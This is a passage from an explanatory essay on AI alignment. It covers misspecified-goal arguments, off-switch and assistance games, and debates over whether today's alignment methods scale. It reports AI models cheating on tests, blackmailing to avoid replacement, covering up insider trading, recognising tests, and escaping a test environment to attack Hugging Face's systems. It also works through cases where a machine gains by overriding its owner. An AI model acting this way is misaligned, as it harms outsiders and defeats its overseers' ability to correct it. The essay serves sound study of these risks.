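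METR considered the cheating it saw in 2025 relatively benign, because the models described it openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. It worried more that training might come to reward concealment. But cheating can harm outsiders even if models never become more broadly deceptive. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and of several other victims. The models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests.

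## The argument from a badly specified goal to a dangerous superintelligence

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face harmed outsiders in pursuit of a test score. According to a much older argument, a superintelligence could do similar harm on a far larger scale. In this argument, people give it a goal that leaves out something they care about, and it pursues the goal so effectively that they lose that thing.

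The argument has four premises:

1. The system strongly pursues a fixed objective.
2. The objective omits things that people value.
3. Strong pursuit of the objective sacrifices what it omits.
4. People cannot correct the system in time.

None of these requires the system to be malicious, or to misunderstand anyone.

### Wiener, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He had been struck by checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. He imagined a similar machine deciding when to fire missiles. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points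 in a way that destroyed the country.

Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, surrounded by unsold bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener warned that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to interfere, its purpose had better be what they really want and not just "a colorful imitation of it". This applies even to a machine that is no more intelligent than they are, if it finishes before they understand what it is doing.

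Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a wish leaves out so much that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, sets it to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck instead. The wish sounds safer than it is because a human rescuer would never consider these plans. Adding that she must live would not be enough, because her son also cares whether she is burned or traumatised, and how the rescue affects other people.

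The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem "perverse instantiation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It occurs when a superintelligence meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. For example, a system told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom added that the system might well understand that its programmers had meant something else, but it would carry on because its goal was to make people smile, not to do what the programmers meant.

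In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that his field had been wrong to give machines fixed objectives and then make the machines better at achieving them. In one of his examples, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it finds a catalyst that does so quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Russell proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

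### Whether something so intelligent could be so obtuse

One objection is that a machine capable of re-engineering the oceans would presumably also understand that people need to breathe. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a careful version of this objection in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She writes that most discussions of the danger imagine a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task but lacks common sense and has no goal until someone gives it one. She finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that intelligence could work this way. In people, intelligence is closely connected to values, a sense of self and a social setting. She therefore expects that a generally intelligent system would have to develop its goals through something like an upbringing.

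Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. One illustration is an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which uses up the world's resources to do so. The example does not prove the thesis.

People who accept the argument concede part of the objection. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, addressed it in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Richard Loosemore, a critic of the argument, had claimed that a machine would be too confused to become powerful if it took "maximise human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand the wish, perhaps better than the person making it. But it would use that understanding, like the rest of its knowledge of the world, to pursue whatever goal its programmers had actually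 given it.

People can also understand the process that made them without feeling any duty to serve its purpose. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes a MIRI research agenda's observation that people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraception. The o3 runs described earlier are a small case of the same kind, since the model could report that its plan went against the user's intention but had produced the plan anyway.

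Mitchell's other claim, that goals develop along with intelligence, is harder to answer, and language models partly support it. Nobody inserts a single goal into them, and their habits come from human text and human ratings. Her claim weakens the scenario in which a programmer types in a fatal instruction, but it is not reassuring by itself, because if developers can't insert goals, they can't be sure which goals will develop. Her evidence also comes from one kind of mind, the brains of social animals, so it is weak evidence about other kinds.

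Another doubt about the first premise is whether real systems pursue anything strongly enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) limits its version of the argument to objectives that score outcomes. Any method that works earns credit under such an objective, including methods nobody thought of. This isn't true when the objective scores actions directly, as when a developer trains a model to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues expect developers to want the riskier, outcome-based kind, because developers can then reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already works this way.

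Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current methods of AI development produce. However, their proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and always chooses the plan with the highest expected score. Training a model on a score does not necessarily produce a model that aims at that score, as Christiano's comparison with evolution illustrated. The proof therefore covers a system that fits the first premise, but it does not show whether developers will build one.

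### What the objective leaves out

The man with the Outcome Pump could describe what he wanted only with a photograph and a measure of distance. Modern developers can train a reward model on human judgements instead of writing the objective by hand, and the model may learn considerations that nobody listed.

Marklund and colleagues reply by counting the information that a developer's examples provide about what people value. They show that the resulting objective can't convey more bits about those values than the examples contain. A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so a million choices supply at most a million bits, about as much as 125,000 characters of plain text. Under their conditions, making an outcome-based objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent would take an impractically large number of bits.

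But developers have another source of information besides ratings, because models are pre-trained on an enormous amount of text about what people like, fear and forbid. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on whether developers can get the knowledge a model gains from that text into the objective.

Human values may also be easier to reproduce than to list. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a 2023 essay by an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, argues that the process that forms people's values is "not that complex". If so, researchers might guide a similar process in an AI system without writing out the values themselves. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about wishes, because a simple process can produce complicated values. The process would still have to produce the right values in a system whose body, history and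 upbringing differ from a person's.

### How much is lost

Small omissions don't always matter. The employee's prompt left out nearly everything she valued, and the worst result was a report of the wrong length. The argument depends on strong pursuit of a goal making an omission harmful, and a small invented example shows when this happens.

Suppose a town has ten units of a resource to divide between factory output, *x*, and clean water, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. The town values the outcome at ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either good is worth less than the one before. The town starts with an even split but tells a machine only to raise *x*. The table also shows the results if the town values the two goods by their square roots instead.

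| Output, *x* | Water, *y* | Value with logarithms | Value with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| 10 | 0 | falls without limit | 3.16 |

If the town's value is calculated with logarithms, moving one unit of water lowers it from 3.22 to 3.18, which the town would hardly notice. Moving 4.9 units lowers it to about −0.01. Moving another 0.09 units, which reduces the remaining water from 0.1 units to 0.01, raises output by less than 1% but lowers the town's value by more than twice as much as moving the first four units did. A weak machine that could move only one unit would seem safe, so testing it would give the town little warning about a strong one.

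With square roots, the machine does the same thing, but the town's value never falls below 3.16, a loss of 29%, which is bad but not catastrophic. The two columns differ only in how badly the town needs water when it has almost none. A guaranteed minimum would have a similar effect. If the machine could not take the last unit of water, the town's value with logarithms would stop falling at 2.20.

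Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine could trade any remaining amount for a little more of an attribute in its objective.

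This is not always harmful, since the lowest possible level may be tolerable, as it was with square roots. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when optimisation must eventually push people's welfare below any given level, and they find two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns of the right kind are sufficient for the first condition. The second depends on which attributes are omitted, since a town would be duller without public sculpture but uninhabitable without water.

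Their example of a recommendation system shows why people might not stop the system in time. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but reward the system only for the first two. Total value rises for a while, then levels off and falls. The same would happen in the imaginary town if it started with two units of output and eight of water. The machine's first three moves would raise the town's value from 2.77 to 3.22, which would give people a reason to leave it running.

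In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, addressed the objection that most tasks have a natural end, so a system need not pursue them to extremes. He used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. A person would stop when the cauldron was full, but a system trying to make it as certain as possible that the cauldron is full always has some reason to add more water, in case of a leak or a faulty sensor. In the comments on Barnett's essay, a defender of the argument explains that the example is about the difficulty of defining even a small task so that maximising it has no serious side effects, and was never about a machine failing to understand the word "fill".

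Another commenter replied that developers already train systems to do limited tasks without such effects, and treat this as ordinary engineering. The commenter anticipated the counterargument that this engineering will break down once systems make plans too complicated for people to supervise. Experience with current systems supports the commenter's objection. An agent asked to shorten a report does not keep shortening it forever, though users do complain of agents that keep running without making progress.

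Marklund and colleagues also conclude that the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot with random settings falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective would rearrange the world. They compare this with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a disaster. In their model, limiting a system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. If the town had started with too little output, it would benefit in the same way from a machine that could move only three units.

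### Whether people could step in

After setting an objective, developers usually watch what the system does, change its training and release a new version. If they can keep doing this, they can repair an omission in the objective before it causes a disaster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that correction can work under certain conditions. In their interactive version, people inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the machine a new objective or switch it off. If the machine might destroy things for no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing, people can choose an objective made up of what they care about most at that moment, and things will improve for a while, but they must revise the objective before the machine has gone too far. If the town starts with an even split and inspects its machine after every unit moved, the first mistake leaves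 it 0.04 worse off. If the machine can move 4.9 units between inspections, the town finds its water almost gone.

This was Wiener's worry about speed. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they don't receive the signals that tell them where their limbs are. An off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. The developer who lost 48,218 live files in under two minutes was in this position.

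A capable system might also resist correction. Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to survive, acquire resources and improve itself, because these help it achieve the goal. Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. A system with a fixed goal has the same reason to prevent people from changing the goal.

The Outcome Pump shows why adding a penalty may not fix this. As a safeguard, the device avoids any future in which the user presses its Emergency Regret Button. But a future in which the user can't reach the button also meets that condition. As the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and crushes him.

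Russell's uncertain machine is meant to have no such incentive, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the machine thinks a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it lets her decide and she always judges correctly, she stops the plan if it is bad and the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the machine serves her better by leaving her able to switch it off.

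The incentive disappears if the machine is certain that the plan is good, since her veto could then only block a good plan. It also disappears if she is a poor judge. If she makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, deferring to her yields 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 3, which is less than the machine gets by acting at once. With these numbers, the machine should override her whenever she is wrong more than 30% of the time. A superintelligence could easily conclude, perhaps correctly, that its owner is wrong that often. Uncertainty about her wishes therefore keeps her in control only while the machine expects to learn something from her decisions.

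### What language models changed

In the older texts, the people setting the goal have no machine that understands what they mean. The Outcome Pump doesn't accept instructions in English, and Bensinger's 2013 essay imagines programmers who have to write a goal into a "seed", an early AI system that later improves itself into a superintelligence. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence how to build the seed, because the seed has to come first. By the time the system understands what they meant, it already has the goal they wrote.

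Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had changed this. He distinguishes understanding human values, which means having knowledge that includes them, from caring about them, which means that they determine what the system does. He places a third idea between these two, which MIRI had called value identification. It means having a function that people can consult and that reliably reports how good an outcome is. A system that only understands values might lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone would not give people such a function.

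Barnett claimed that GPT-4 came close to solving the problem of value identification, with judgement approaching an ordinary person's. It gave reasonable answers to moral questions and generally did what users intended rather than what they literally said. MIRI's researchers had presented value identification as hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should now think alignment is easier than they had thought. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

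Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks complexity matters because a complicated set of values is harder to get into a system's preferences than a simple one, however well the system can predict those values. In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to say that the story was about the complexity of what people need an AI to want. Barnett objected that he had never accused anyone of thinking the prediction would be hard, and he does say so several times in his essay.

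One reader summarized the dispute as a short exchange, and Barnett accepted the summary as fair. In it, Yudkowsky holds that human values are so complex that a system is unlikely to end up with them by chance. Barnett holds that the instruction can now be short, because a line of code can tell the system to ask GPT what is good. The reply was that a line of code telling the system to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model inside the system could have all the information the system has.

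The history supports Barnett on one point. Bensinger acknowledges that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early. Yudkowsky had praised a 2010 remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If machines had learned to understand English only just before they became superintelligent, nobody would have had time to use that understanding to set their goals. In fact they learned it years earlier, and developers already use language models to judge the outputs of other models. Bensinger doubts that this solves much of the problem, but one step in his 2013 essay requires programmers to specify a goal without help, and nobody builds AI that way any more.

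Barnett accepts that his evidence is weaker on whether a system cares about human welfare. Bensinger's side explains the difference between understanding and caring with the idea that reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about other subjects, and training will correct its reasoning. But a system can predict chemistry or the economy well without valuing human welfare, so success at those tasks does not correct its goals.

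A critic replied that training penalises whatever developers choose to penalise. If half of a model's training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as false beliefs. Defenders of the argument responded that training can reward or penalise only conduct, not the goal behind it. Suppose a system's real goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and it believes that pleasing its trainers will help. It will behave as well in training as a system that cares about people, and receive the same rewards. The critic answered that a model acquires its goals from the behaviour that training reinforces, so it would have no reason to develop an interest in pi. In 2023, neither side had an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

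It is also unclear what would count as evidence that a system cares about what people want. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't hold them, and what that claim would mean. Another was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the problem was whether a powerful system would care robustly. It would need to have no competing goals, apply its values correctly in new situations, and keep them when it pursued its aims much harder. He said he would change his mind if there were a model that nobody could talk out of its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs. This is a more useful standard than whether a model "really" cares, because researchers can test for it.

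### The argument without a written goal

The newest version of the argument, in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), does not rely on a badly written goal. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's main claim as follows: if people build superhuman AI, the default outcome is that they lose control of it. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope. Soares used a comparison to human evolution to argue that an AI that mostly does what people want during training may not do so once it becomes more capable.

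Evolution favoured ancestors who had more children by giving them a desire for sex, which usually led to children. Once people were capable enough to invent contraception, they could satisfy that desire without having children. Similarly, training might reward a model for helping people but give it drives that lead to helpful behaviour only under the conditions of training.

This changes the premises. The system may pursue several drives instead of one fixed objective, and wording no longer explains what those drives omit. A perfect instruction would not help, because the system would understand it but act on its drives instead. The argument still needs the other two premises, that strong pursuit of the wrong drives would sacrifice what people value and that people would be unable to stop it.

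The new version of the argument fits language models better than the stories about genies do. A year after his essay, Barnett wrote that many people around 2015 had expected an AI to pursue a programmed goal to its logical extreme, and that this poorly described models that usually do what users mean. Soares can accept that today's models usually do this and still deny that it is much evidence about more capable ones. But the new version is also harder to test, because misbehavior by a model counts as evidence for it and good behavior counts for little against it.

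Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on parables where readers would expect evidence. They are not neutral, since they were responding to critics of their own work, who say it will destroy the world, but theirs is a fair criticism of the evolutionary comparison. Evolution is a single case, and it differs from training in important ways. Developers inspect the results of training and adjust the process when a model drifts from what they intended, but nobody did this as humans evolved. The comparison shows that selecting for a result can produce a creature that doesn't want that result, but not how often this happens or whether developers would notice in time.

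A Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven and names three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third question matters for both versions of the argument. If systems become more capable gradually, developers may see milder failures first and learn from them. But those failures won't prepare developers if the drives that matter appear only once a system can no longer be stopped.

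## Does success with everyday requests carry over to superintelligence?

Developers have learned a good deal from mild failures. GPT-3 answered a request for an explanation with a list of further requests, while current assistants can usually work out that a manager with two minutes to read wants a single page. Some researchers see this as real progress towards a safe superintelligence, but others see it as progress on an easier problem that is also called alignment.

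Both sides expect a superintelligence to understand what people mean. They disagree about whether the methods that get today's models to act on that understanding will keep working, and whether anyone would notice if those methods failed.

### How the two problems differ

The employee can judge the shortened report herself, because she knows what her manager needs and can read a page in a minute. If a government asked a superintelligence to redesign the national power grid, engineers could check parts of the plan, but they might miss a weakness that only a far more capable mind would notice. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that overseeing a smarter system is hard because its overseers can't reliably tell whether it did the right thing. He wrote that developers had not really faced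 this problem yet. They sometimes needed one model's help to review another's work, but only because there was so much to review.

Everyday mistakes are also easier to fix. The employee can ask for a new draft, and even the professor who lost his syllabus got it back from Dropbox. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describes the outcome people fear from superintelligence as a loss of control. In this scenario, AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, until the systems are the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. He adds that this need not be a single coordinated takeover, since many systems with different aims could go wrong separately.

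Most everyday mistakes are recoverable, so developers can correct them in the next version. If an attempt at superintelligence went badly enough, nobody would be able to train another version.

Developers also rely on models behaving the same way in tests as in use. A model that goes badly wrong once in a thousand tasks would pass 3,000 independent tests without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so a clean record is good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. This calculation doesn't apply if the model can recognise tests and behaves better during them. Some current models show signs of recognising tests, and a superintelligence with goals of its own would have a reason to behave well until testing was over.

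Finally, a request to shorten a report affects few people besides the employee and her manager. Instructions to a superintelligence could affect everyone, including people who would object to them, so it matters much more whose intention the system serves.

### The case that it carries over

An assistant that serves the employee well has to infer what she wants from incomplete evidence, notice when it is unsure and accept correction. A superintelligence would need to do the same, among other things. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recalls that in 2019, leading researchers were debating whether an AI could ever understand human values. The dominant method at the time was trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was unclear how anyone would teach such a program what people care about. Pre-training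 on human text has since supplied much of that knowledge as a by-product.

Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that practice also produces methods. He became nervous in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests, deceiving people and, in some test scenarios, blackmailing them to avoid being replaced. Anthropic measures such behaviour with an auditing agent, a model that tries to provoke another model into misconduct while a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in September 2025 than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated the kind of misconduct that includes blackmail.

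Leike doesn't think these methods would work unchanged on a superintelligence. He says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. But he argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. This model can then work out how to align its more capable successors. People could check its work because it would be no more capable than they are. Success with current models matters because Leike expects the first automated researcher to be a modest improvement on them.

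Carlsmith's target is similarly limited. He thinks safe help from a barely superintelligent system would be enough, even without methods that work at every level of capability, because that system could advise people on whether and how to go further.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety in December 2025, goes further than Leike. In *Alignment will happen by default* (2025), he argues that intent alignment "is basically happening". One of his examples is a simulated trading agent whose colleagues warn it about insider trading but also say that everyone is counting on it. The agent makes the illegal trade and covers it up. Garriga-Alonso thinks it inferred that its managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. The rate of such behaviour fell almost to zero when the system prompt strongly discouraged it and rose almost to 100% when the prompt encouraged it.

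The trading agent doesn't represent every case of misconduct, because clearer instructions don't always prevent it. For example, o3 kept planning to cheat in most of METR's runs even when the prompt told it not to.

Readers of the essay disagreed even about how to describe an everyday failure. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a large scanned document, and it invented some. When asked for real ones, it invented more. This reader thought the model had probably registered that it couldn't read the file, and noted that the inventions were exactly what a user would hope to find. Another reader called it an ordinary error and pointed out that a made-up weather report will always look like a weather report. When Garriga-Alonso tried the same request, the free version of ChatGPT replied that it could not read the file, while the paid version supplied one very short but genuine quotation.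 The invented quotations could have come from a model that tried and failed, or from one that training had taught to look successful.

Garriga-Alonso also expects developers to keep getting more attempts. In remarks that Transformer quotes, he says no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly.

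### The off-switch game

Further attempts are only useful if the system accepts correction. Seth Herd, who distinguished value alignment from personal intent alignment, considers this openness to correction the main attraction of building systems to follow instructions. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) proposes a version called "do what I mean and check", in which the system predicts the likely results of a major request and checks them with the person before acting. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly matches people at most kinds of thinking.) A rescuer built this way would have told the man in the wheelchair about the gas explosion before causing it. Developers could also instruct such a system to report honestly on how it works, so they wouldn't have to get everything right the first time.

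One reason to expect a system to accept correction comes from a mathematical argument. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the relationship between a person and a robot as a game, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but at the start only she knows what that is. Both do best when she teaches the robot what she wants and it learns from her.

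*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and the same colleagues, asks when the robot would let her turn it off. The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or show her the plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with a chance of 0.6 and −10 with a chance of 0.4. By the same arithmetic as for Russell's uncertain machine, acting at once is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 6 if she always judges correctly. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, she lets a good plan through with a chance of 1 − *e* and a bad one with a chance of *e*. Waiting is then worth:

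0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This exceeds 2 only when *e* is below 0.4, the chance that the plan is bad. If a good plan would gain as much as a bad one would lose, a robot inclined to act should defer only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong about the plan.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person never errs, waiting for her decision is never worse than the robot's alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. They also studied a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. In that case, they found that waiting is better only if the robot's uncertainty is large enough to outweigh her errors. They also give an example of when a machine should not defer to a person: a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car should not have an off switch.

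Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, like an agent that asks the employee before opening each file.

### What happens as the machine learns

As a robot learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this objection. People can tell an uncertain AI that it should let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But the AI would do even better to learn that fact by observing them, and then their argument would no longer apply.

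The table uses the same stakes as before, with a person who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 |

When the machine is 99% confident in a plan, it does better by ignoring her. Defenders of the approach reply that this is no loss if the machine's confidence is justified. Out of a hundred such plans, the machine would be wrong about one, while she would block about five good ones. They also doubt that a machine would ever become certain about human values, because different sets of values can explain the same behaviour.

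This reply doesn't cover a machine that is confident and wrong, which is when an off switch is needed. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paper clips but uncertain which colour is humanity's favourite.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through a similar case. In his game, there is a 10% chance that an error has reversed a sign in the machine's model of what people value. Half the time, the error leads the machine to ignore the order to shut down and take an action that lowers people's utility by 50. This 5% chance lowers their utility by 2.5 on average, more than the 2 they could gain if everything went well, so no strategy makes the machine worth using. If the designers build it to obey the shutdown order, people can expect to gain 0.9, but only if the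 machine can't avoid situations in which they can give the order. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on the machine's entire model of human values being free of error.

Even an AI without errors may have a reason not to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

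| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, her best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. But if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best arrangement therefore has the AI sometimes act without asking her, even though she never makes a mistake and they share the same goals. The problem disappears if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. The employee's agent can usually do that, but a superintelligence might know far more than she could take in.

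Philosophers have also questioned the model's assumptions about learning. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI might not value learning, or might value it and still not learn people's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch and learn what it needs before deciding.

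*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a different way to make a system defer, which it credits to Christiano. Developers can reward the system for deferring and penalise it for avoiding shutdown, in the hope that training produces a system that accepts correction. This is closer to how companies train language models, and it doesn't require the system to stay uncertain. The off-switch game can't show whether the habit would survive in a far more capable system.

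### Training an assistant that can't see the goal

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny artificial worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The player sees a transparent outline of the finished house, but the assistant has to infer which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player wants, using only what is already there and what the player does.

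A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to place almost no blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues then built a system in which one part estimates what the house will look like and what the player will do next, and another part uses those estimates to plan. With a simulated player, this assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert.

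The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. It did this without being programmed to, because it treated the player's actions as evidence of what she wanted, which is the idea behind assistance games.

The experiment shows that such training can work with a very large number of goals, but these goals are unusually easy to work with. Each house is an exact arrangement of blocks that doesn't change, and a program scores every move correctly. Nothing in the game corresponds to an off switch. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second model could judge each conversation against a task description hidden from the assistant. That would reward clarifying questions, because only the final result would count. But someone has to write those descriptions, and an omission in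 them would mislead the judge as well as the assistant.

### The case that it doesn't carry over

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) states the opposing view most directly. Product alignment means getting models to do roughly what people ask. The essay argues that this work attracts most of the effort because it is profitable, its experiments give quick results, and funders can see whether a project is succeeding. The essay accepts that well-behaved products might help with the harder problem of aligning superintelligence, but denies that solving product alignment would solve that problem too.

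The essay mainly argues that a superintelligence that understood its situation could break three assumptions researchers normally make about experiments: that they can repeat one without a disaster, that their subject isn't faking the data, and that nothing has shaped the results to persuade them. It also argues, as Bensinger does, that feedback from the world corrects a system's mistakes at a task but not its goals.

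David Krueger draws a related distinction in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* between getting models to do what people want and "getting LLMs to *want* to do what we want". He compares training to giving a dog treats for doing tricks. The trainer can see the trick, but not what the dog will do when there are no treats. Krueger therefore treats assurance, or establishing whether a system can be trusted, as a separate problem that could be harder than alignment. He writes that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the people who work there.

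Hubinger thinks current models are "pretty well aligned", and says that choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical person would be a close call. But he remains worried because he thinks developers have solved only the easy versions of the problems. When models misbehaved, they often wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning, and researchers could provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios. Removing such visible misconduct provides little evidence that developers can remove misconduct that a more capable model could hide.

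Early in 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem arising from pre-training alone at 5–10%. He has since lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models have continued to behave like predictors of text without goals of their own. He had also given an estimate of 10–15% for the danger that reinforcement learning accidentally selects a bad character from the many that a model can imitate. So far, the bad characters have resembled science-fiction villains, but he expects more capable models to imitate their best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, which could include hiding its aims well.

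He gave the highest chance, 20–25%, to training that rewards results over long periods. Training a model to run a business profitably for years, for example, would reward it for gathering resources and influence and avoiding shutdown. A model that developed a long-term aim this way could behave well in training to protect that aim, like the imagined system that wanted to calculate digits of pi. In late 2025, Hubinger thought developers had done too little of this training for the danger to appear, but were moving towards doing more.

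### Replies to the case against

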